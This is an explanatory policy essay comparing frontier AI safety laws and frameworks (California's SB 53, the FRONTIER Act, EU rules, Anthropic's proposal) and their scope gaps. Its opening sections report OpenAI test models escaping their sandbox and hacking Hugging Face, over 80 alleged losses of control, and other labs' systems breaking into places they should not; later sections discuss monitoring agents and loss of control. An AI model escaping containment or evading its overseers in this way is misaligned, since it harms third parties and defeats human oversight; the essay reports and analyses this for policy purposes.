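In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no duty under SB 53. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

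OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Companies are usually expected to prefer fewer rules, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI may have wanted credit for asking, but it is unlikely to have proposed a duty it thought it could not meet.

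Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating. In September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI and said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws. The state sued in November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

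NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said their systems broke into places they should not have. These admissions support OpenAI's view that containing agents is hard, and perhaps no lab can yet do it reliably.

However, NPR also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. After the attack, the company said it was adding stronger controls and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). So OpenAI could have taken at least some of these precautions before July.

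The lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. If SB 53 had covered the same incidents, the maximum penalty under it would have been $80 million. The state is also asking the court to order changes and take any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI may defeat them.

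### What the frameworks commit companies to

A law that enforces companies' own frameworks is easy to obey if the frameworks promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

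Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company clearly states the most risk it will accept in each area. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0 percent, one that covers it partially gets 25 percent, and one that covers it in substantial detail gets 75 percent. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it. The researchers then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas.

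The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on each criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 10 while another scored 20 and 60. Their averages would be 45 and 40, but the peer ceiling would be 70.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
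| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one company has already made each of these promises, so the ceiling is useful evidence of what is feasible. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices mostly involve appointing people and giving them authority. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Large companies in other industries routinely fill such posts, so AI developers probably can too.

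The researchers scored only what the frameworks say, against an aspirational standard, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a lab does 18 percent of what it could. A careful company would score badly if its document were vague, and a company could score well with an impressive document that nobody follows. The researchers give xAI as an example of poor follow-through, because it promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that was scored.

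### Voluntary testing by the US government

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created another scheme for testing models before release, which developers can decline to join. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, which covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified set of tests, and developers can ask whether their models do. The order also states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

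Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes this as up to 30 days before release, but selected companies may receive a model weeks before the public does, and the developer may keep changing it in between. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the order's terms. Thirty days includes about 21 working days, so the American maximum is roughly equal to the minimum that the EU code recommends for outside evaluators.

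The administration finalised the details by early August but had not published them a month later, so outsiders did not know what standards it was applying. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

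Altman's statement suggests that a lab can fit some government testing into a major release. It does not show how long officials had, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The scheme also provides little evidence about whether developers could comply with a binding rule, because a company that finds the schedule inconvenient can stay out.

### A lab that releases a model every eight weeks

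A lab might finish training a new model every eight weeks and want to release each one immediately. If a new law required six weeks of full tests and then a three-week outside review, customers would get each model nine weeks after its training ended, when the lab had already finished training the next one.

The lab can still release a model every eight weeks. If it finishes training models in weeks 0, 8 and 16, it can release them in weeks 9, 17 and 25. Its testers are busy for six weeks out of every eight. This schedule works as long as every model passes its tests.

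If the reviewers reject the first model in week 9 and the lab spends two weeks repairing its safeguards, the model is ready for another full test in week 11. But the testers are working on the second model until week 14, and the third arrives in week 16, which leaves them two weeks for a test that takes six. The lab must hire a second team, delay the later models or persuade the regulator to accept a smaller test of the repairs.

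Outside reviewers would have the same difficulty. Five labs on this schedule would need 15 weeks of review every eight weeks. Two review teams could provide 16, and one serious dispute would use up the spare week.

The lab and the regulator can relieve the pressure in three ways. The table compares them with a full test of every model, assuming a screening test takes one week.

| Approach | Releases a year | Full tests or company reviews a year | Wait before release |
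|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of every model | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9 weeks |
| Staged tests, with a full test of every third model | 6.5 | About 2 | 1 week for most models |
| Review of the company every six months | 6.5 | 2 | None |
| A release every 12 weeks, with full tests | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9 weeks |

Staged tests, in which a quick screen decides which models need a full test, save the most time with the least change to the law. But most models will reach the public without a full test, including any dangerous ones that the screen misses. Staged tests also save less time as progress speeds up. If progress were twice as fast, METR's fourfold rule would require a full test of about every second model.

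A review of the company covers its test methods, its monitoring and the models it uses internally, and no release has to wait for it. Anthropic's regular risk reports support this kind of review. But the lab can release three models in the 26 weeks between reviews, so reviewers may discover a danger only after customers have the model. The EU code combines the two approaches. Kodama and Chen explain that developers should bring in outside evaluators for each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". That saves effort on minor updates, but someone has to decide which updates are minor.

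If the lab releases models less often, it can still fully test every model and have three weeks in each cycle for repairs. But it loses revenue, and users wait longer for improvements, including tools that help defenders find security flaws. The lab would also have more time to use new models internally before anyone else saw them, so limiting releases does little to reduce the dangers of internal use.

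Labs can slow down when they choose to. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold for longer. A Google DeepMind employee argued that only the leading companies are in a position to do this, and doubted that xAI ever would. A law that imposed the same wait on every covered developer would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, though developers the law didn't cover could still gain on them.

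Company reviews are the easiest of the three for the lab, and they are enough for a policy meant to inform the public. A policy meant to stop dangerous releases needs staged tests, slower releases or both.

### Whether feasible rules only ratify current practice

If legislators judge feasibility by what labs already do, their laws will change very little. SB 53 is open to this criticism. Anthropic, which supported the law, praised it for formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

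Anthropic defends the law by arguing that it stops companies from quietly abandoning these practices as models improve or competition grows. This is a benefit because companies have often loosened their frameworks. But a developer can limit which of its promises are legally binding. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It can therefore put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document and limit the binding one to duties it is confident it can meet.

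A law could use SaferAI's peer ceiling as its standard, requiring every covered developer to adopt the best promise that any of them has made on each subject. This would triple the median score, although no company has tried to keep all those promises at once. It would also give companies a reason not to be the first to promise something, because the best promise on each subject would become law. The rule would not help where every company is weak. For example, all twelve frameworks scored between 0 and 10 percent on finding previously unidentified kinds of risk.

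Mandatory standards can also lead companies to develop methods that do not exist when the law passes. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. No manufacturer had equipment ready for mass production that could meet the standard, and the industry asked for more time. The Environmental Protection Agency refused in 1972. In 1973, a federal appeals court sent the decision back in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* because the agency had not adequately shown that the technology would be available. The agency then allowed a one-year delay but set interim limits.

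Those limits were strict enough that manufacturers fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters in the 1975 model year. Lead in petrol ruins the converters, so the agency also made large filling stations sell unleaded fuel. The law created a mass market for a technology that carmakers had said they could not deliver in time. But after further delays, the full limits for the two pollutants took effect in 1980 and 1981, about five years later than Congress had demanded.

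Carmakers had advantages that AI developers lack. Chemists already understood how catalysts worked, and inspectors could tell whether a device succeeded by measuring the exhaust in grams per mile. The closest match in AI is work that labs know how to do but have not done at sufficient scale, such as isolating test environments, monitoring agents, training evaluators and preparing laboratory trials in advance. A deadline could speed up all of this work, particularly if the government paid for part of the evaluators' training, much as it had to arrange the supply of unleaded fuel.

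A deadline is much less likely to produce a reliable test for hidden aims. Researchers do not agree on what such a test would measure, and a developer under pressure might offer one that looks convincing but wrongly clears models. A law that requires this kind of test therefore has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without an adequate one. It could allow a short extension after a public finding that the developer had tried in good faith, as the Clean Air Act did. In the meantime, the developer could release the model only with the safeguards that a failed test would have required.

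## What a narrow scope leaves uncovered

Coverage is the share of a risk that falls under a policy's duties. Even if labs obeyed every duty in a small policy, the public would still face the risks it doesn't cover, such as a dangerous model from a firm too small to be subject to the policy.

### Whom and what four policies cover

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June 2026 framework are proposals. The EU column below combines the AI Act with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice on the most advanced models.

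| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Revenue or spending | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. For a licensed verifier: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Above $500 million in annual AI revenue, or above $1 billion a year on AI research and development | No minimum, but simpler compliance may be available to small firms |
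| Risk categories | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control | The same, plus help with cyber weapons | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other risks the developer identifies |
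| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The same | In line with SB 53 | No fixed number |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Similar summaries to the Commerce Department; verifiers also assess internal use | Public risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than released ones | The code counts the developer's own use as use |

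The tenfold difference between a training threshold of 10^25 operations and one of 10^26 affects many models. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers keep these figures private. The three models above 10^26 came from xAI and OpenAI, yet Anthropic has also written a compliance framework for SB 53.

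Coverage also depends on whether a lab must meet all of a policy's size tests or only one. A lab that spends $3 billion a year on AI research but has no revenue would escape the heavier duties under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would cover it because high spending alone is enough. A lab that kept its best models for its own use could be in this position.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs officials to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous, and only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover them.

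The other policies are more flexible. The EU's AI Office can designate a model that falls below its threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review the criteria every year and might add a threshold based on models' abilities. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, but only legislators can adopt them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers well behind the frontier became dangerous. The final text, which AGORA reproduces, only acknowledges that further legislation may be needed for such developers.

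The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers. They worried that it would cover too many companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and still miss dangerous ones that better algorithms have made smaller.

Both American texts also exclude information that people can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook. But a model can help a novice by collecting scattered public facts, putting them in order and correcting the novice's mistakes, and a developer might argue that the exclusion covers this help too.

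Gaps in the FRONTIER Act could matter more than gaps in California's law, because state laws might no longer cover what the federal law misses. The bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Rep. Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The narrow scope is deliberate. Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Congress could still change the scope. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of future AI legislation as unclear.

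### Four invented cases

These cases show how the policies work at their edges:

- **Small firm:** A company trains a very capable model with 8×10^24 operations. It earns $40 million a year and spends $60 million a year on AI.
- **Unreleased model:** A leading lab, far above every size threshold, uses a new model only for its own research.
- **Foreign release:** A company based outside the United States and the EU trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and publishes its weights. For the past three years, it has earned $300 million and spent $700 million on AI annually.
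- **Small frauds:** AI agents built on a large developer's model commit 40,000 frauds in a year without meaningful human oversight, taking $50,000 each time.

| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the AI Office designates the model |
| Unreleased model | Covered, with confidential summaries | Covered, with outside assessment | Covered if substantially riskier than released models | Covered by the code, but the legal duty is uncertain |
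| Foreign release | Basic duties only | Safety framework and yearly audit, but no licensed verifier | Not covered | Covered if the model is on the EU market |
| Small frauds | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered as a wider risk |

### The small firm's model

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024. CSIS quotes his warning at the time that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

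The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the small firm could match a model trained with 10^26 operations about 28 months after that model appeared.

Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 can already help novices make a known biological weapon. If its training took 5×10^26 operations, a figure used here only for illustration, another developer could reach the same ability below California's compute threshold after about 18 months, and below the EU's after about three and a half years.

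Small models have sometimes caught up much faster. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, although its training probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models perform better when they reason for longer before answering, and a threshold for training computation doesn't count that extra computation. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together, and the combined system may be as dangerous as one large model.

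The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to the problem in January 2025 with R1, a model it had reportedly trained for only about $6 million. CSIS notes that the full cost, including earlier experiments, seems to have been much higher. New York legislators removed a clause on distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, before the final version of their bill. The clause would still have missed small models that developers made efficient in other ways.

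A computation threshold gives officials time to prepare. By the time a small firm's model gains a dangerous ability, officials may have known about that ability for a year or two and may have taken precautions, such as controlling DNA synthesis. If they haven't, the small firm's model is about as dangerous as the leading lab's was, and nobody is required to test it.

### The unreleased model

All four policies address internal use but differ in who finds out about it. California exempts developers' summaries from its public records law. Anthropic's framework would require a public report, though the developer would decide whether its internal model was "substantially riskier" than its released ones.

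The EU's position is less clear. Kodama and Chen quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A lab that never sold its research model could argue that the Act did not apply to it.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of this gap, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the escape of models it was still testing. While the bill was before the legislature, an amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

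The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of learning about it. Anthropic's framework keeps California's requirement that someone be killed or injured. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column about the bill, complained that people were largely treating the escape as a mistake to learn from, without making new rules.

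### The foreign release

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, without specifying where that person must be. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". The foreign developer in the example therefore has duties under both, but an American fine may do little to deter a company with no American offices or assets. No government can recall the published weights once people have copied them.

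Leaving out foreign developers matters because they are not far behind. OpenAI introduced its reasoning method with o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach, and published its weights. None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR counted by December 2025 came from a Chinese company.

Domestic rules can still help a little. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an American lab that fails to protect a powerful training method, which a foreign government then steals and uses to build its own models. A security duty on the lab would make the theft harder, but it would not affect a method that foreign researchers discovered themselves.

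Anthropic's main answer is to prepare society for attacks that use AI models. The second half of its framework recommends measures such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which take years to build. These measures would protect people whoever built the model, including a small firm.

### The 40,000 frauds

The frauds cost $2 billion in total, twice the American damage threshold, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act list theft by false pretences among their crimes. But both laws count only damage from a single incident, and each fraud is 20,000 times smaller than the threshold. Neither law defines "single incident", so a court could treat one coordinated campaign as one incident. It would be much harder to treat frauds by thousands of unrelated criminals that way just because they used the same model.

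In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges more than 80 losses of control, which show how small failures can accumulate. Evidence on the total damage from small AI incidents is much weaker, partly because nobody is required to add it up. California's planned yearly reports will cover only critical safety incidents, so they would leave out frauds.

The EU's system has lower thresholds. Developers must report the death of one person within 10 days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. A $50,000 fraud might still be too small to count as serious harm, but a series of medium-sized incidents would leave a record.

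This gap may not require a broader safety policy, because fraud is already illegal and banks can adapt as cases appear. Legislators could also change the definition to count related incidents over a year, without adding any tests. They would have to decide which incidents were related, and developers would need to know how people outside the company were using their models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

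In a 2025 Carnegie paper written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier laws should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models, mainly because much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. Testing a lab's models would not reveal, for instance, that the lab had hired someone who sabotages its safety systems, or had quietly abolished the committee that reviews its riskiest decisions.

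Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because AI companies keep changing their models and the systems around them. Regulators can approve each drug individually because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas they supervise the whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if its controls fail.

Testing models separately can also miss dangers that come from using them together. Suppose a lab has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model whose training included dangerous biological data. The agent passes a safety test for biological weapons because it lacks the knowledge, and the weaker model passes because it can't plan or carry out a long task. Together, they might have both the knowledge and the ability to use it. People reviewing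 the company could ask who has access to both models and whether anyone has connected them.

Company-based rules also reduce arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a rule that covers every new release has to define "new". A company-based rule could require regular reports on all the developer's models, plus a report on any major decision likely to increase their abilities or risks, whatever the company called it.

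One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer's size already includes its affiliates.

The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules.

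Their approach would help most with the unreleased model, because a company's duties would not depend on releasing it. It would not help with the small firm. Their sample threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would also leave out the foreign developer, even though its model was trained with well over 10^26 operations.

A policy could cover any company that exceeds either a computation threshold or a spending threshold. This would include a foreign developer and a lab that spends $3 billion without selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such mixed triggers worth exploring, though these triggers would keep some of the problems of measuring computation.

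### Risks that fit no short list

Some existential risks might never appear as a single incident. One is an extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Another is a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer change direction.

Neither is a separate category on any of the four lists in the table. The EU code comes closest, since it includes concentration of power among the examples developers should consider when they look for further risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess the code's four specified risks and are also expected to look for others. A developer could therefore consider concentration of power and conclude that its model poses no significant risk of it.

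People who try to seize power usually need help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that did this work obediently would remove the need for their help. Testers can check whether a model will help a user plan a coup or rig an election, and look for signs that someone has trained it to serve a particular person. But a model that refuses such requests from the public may still obey the people who control it, and they may also control the tests.

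Better control over AI could increase the danger that people use it to seize power. A model that always follows its developer's orders would do well on a test for loss of control, but it would also be the most useful model to a developer who wanted to seize power. Both American definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they would not cover an administration that used AI to expand its power within the law.

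A gradual loss of human influence is even harder to find by testing models. Suppose that each year organisations hand AI a tenth of the decisions people still make, because it is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes. After 10 years people would make about 35 percent of the decisions they make now, and after 20 years about 12 percent. Every model could be honest, harmless and willing to accept correction. The danger depends on how many institutions rely on such models and whether those institutions could still manage without them.

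Researchers could measure how much control people in an institution have given up to an AI system by recording how often a person reviews the system's decisions, how often that person overrules it, and whether the institution can still work when the system is off. Tests of persuasion and deception would help identify models that encourage people to give up control, but they would not detect people giving it up willingly.

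Courts, elections and competition law already limit power, and a safety law for a few AI labs may be the wrong tool for doing so. That is a good reason to keep these risks out of a list of model tests. But the existing protections may not be strong enough, because they developed in societies where rulers and companies needed many people's cooperation.

### When a narrow policy removes more risk

A broader policy covers more dangers, but testers and officials may do each part of the work less well. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

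risk removed = coverage × detection × response × compliance

Detection is the share of the covered risk that tests find. Response is the share of the detected risk that safeguards would remove. Compliance is the share of those safeguards that developers carry out. The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | Coverage | Detection | Response | Compliance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
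| Broad | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The narrow policy removes 30 percent of the risk, and the broad one removes 19 percent. The broad policy has lower detection because it includes dangers that are harder to test for. Compliance is also lower because developers have more duties and officials have less time to check each one.

Changing these assumptions can reverse the result. The broad policy removes more risk than the narrow one if its compliance rises from 0.50 to above about 0.80, perhaps because the government hires enough inspectors. The same is true if detection rises to that level, or if both rise to about 0.64.

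The result also reverses if the narrow policy's coverage falls below about 0.38. Suppose its coverage shrinks by a fifth each year as smaller and foreign developers catch up, while everything else stays the same. It falls from 0.60 to 0.48, then 0.38, then 0.31, so the broad policy is ahead by the third year. The FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering its thresholds could therefore become a drawback.

The formula can mislead if coverage counts the ways a catastrophe could happen without weighting them by severity. For example, there might be 20 equally likely disasters, 19 of which would each kill 1,000 people and one of which would kill a million. The narrow policy would cover 12, and the broad policy would cover those 12 plus seven more. The table shows the share of expected deaths each policy would prevent, using the same figures for detection, response and compliance.

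| Who covers the worst disaster | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 50% | 20% |
| Only the broad policy | 0.6% | 20% |
| Neither policy | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The narrow policy covers 60 percent of the disasters in every row, but almost all the expected deaths come from a single disaster. The narrow policy is much better than the broad one if it covers that disaster, but it prevents almost none of the expected deaths if only the broad policy does.

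The 20 percent in the middle row depends on the assumption that tests detect the worst disaster half the time. If the worst disaster is an extreme concentration of power and tests of models cannot detect it, the broad policy prevents only about 0.4 percent of expected deaths, slightly less than the narrow one. Widening a policy to include the internal use of unreleased models is more promising, because testers can examine those models with existing methods.

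## Whether to settle for a small policy

A policy with gaps this large may still be worth passing if nothing stronger is available. The argument for accepting one has four premises:

1. A small policy removes some risk now.
2. Stronger policies are out of reach for the time being.
3. Passing a small policy does not make a stronger one less likely.
4. A small policy builds institutions that a stronger one would need.

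A legislator voting on a small bill only has to believe that it does some good and doesn't get in the way of anything better. Campaigners have limited time, so before they spend it on a small bill they also need to ask whether a stronger one could pass.

### What a small policy achieves now

A small policy does the most good at companies that don't already do what it requires. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law requiring those tests would have changed a good deal, mostly at the other four.

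Laws that only require disclosure have less effect, even on companies that lag behind. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he has learned a lot from the risk reports that labs have published, including things that embarrassed the labs. But he doesn't know how to write a legal requirement for such reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

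In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model could find security flaws. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have chosen differently. Disclosure laws leave this choice to the developer, while a law with a test, a pass mark and the power to block a release would not. The first premise is true of both kinds of law, but the laws now in force probably remove only a little risk.

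### What state legislators have passed

Most of the evidence that stronger policies are out of reach comes from the states. California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report on what to do instead.

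That report emphasised transparency, as did Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost more before becoming law. Its early versions required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing high-risk models in the state, but the final version contained none of these provisions.

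| Bill | Outcome | Outside audits | Shutdown or release limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Required | Developers must be able to shut models down |
| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | Added, then removed | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025 | In the first version, then removed | Ban on high-risk releases, then removed |
| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted in 2026 | Required | No shutdown duty |

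Of the three enacted state laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Michigan legislators were considering a bill with a similar requirement, though CSIS warned in June 2026 that it might not survive.

Asking for little did not guarantee success either. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

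These outcomes show what legislators would pass while AI companies opposed outside audits and the White House opposed nearly all state regulation. Part of that opposition weakened in 2026. After Mythos, the administration briefly considered requiring government review before release, though in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. The Illinois law also shows that mandatory audits were possible by then in at least one state.

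### Where the federal bills stand

The main federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was then sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it, and the rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act.

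According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on that bill and a December floor vote on a combined package. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She has published a summary, but the full text was not yet out at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

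Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would need the votes of at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

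Voters are more willing than the president to regulate AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. The exit poll doesn't show which rules people want, and some of those voters may have cared mainly about electricity prices.

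A strong federal law is therefore very unlikely in the next few weeks and uncertain in 2027. States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more of them in November. The second premise is true for now but may not stay true for long, so people who rely on it should say how long they expect it to hold.

### How Amodei's proposals changed

The recent proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, show how quickly a judgement about what is possible can go out of date.

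| Date | What Amodei asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Require developers to publish their test policies and safeguards |
| January 2026 | Pass transparency laws and control exports of chips |
| June 2026 | Require third-party tests for four dangers, with power to block a release |
| September 2026 | Help AI companies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress |
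| November 2026 | Add a waiting period between model generations and power to block training |

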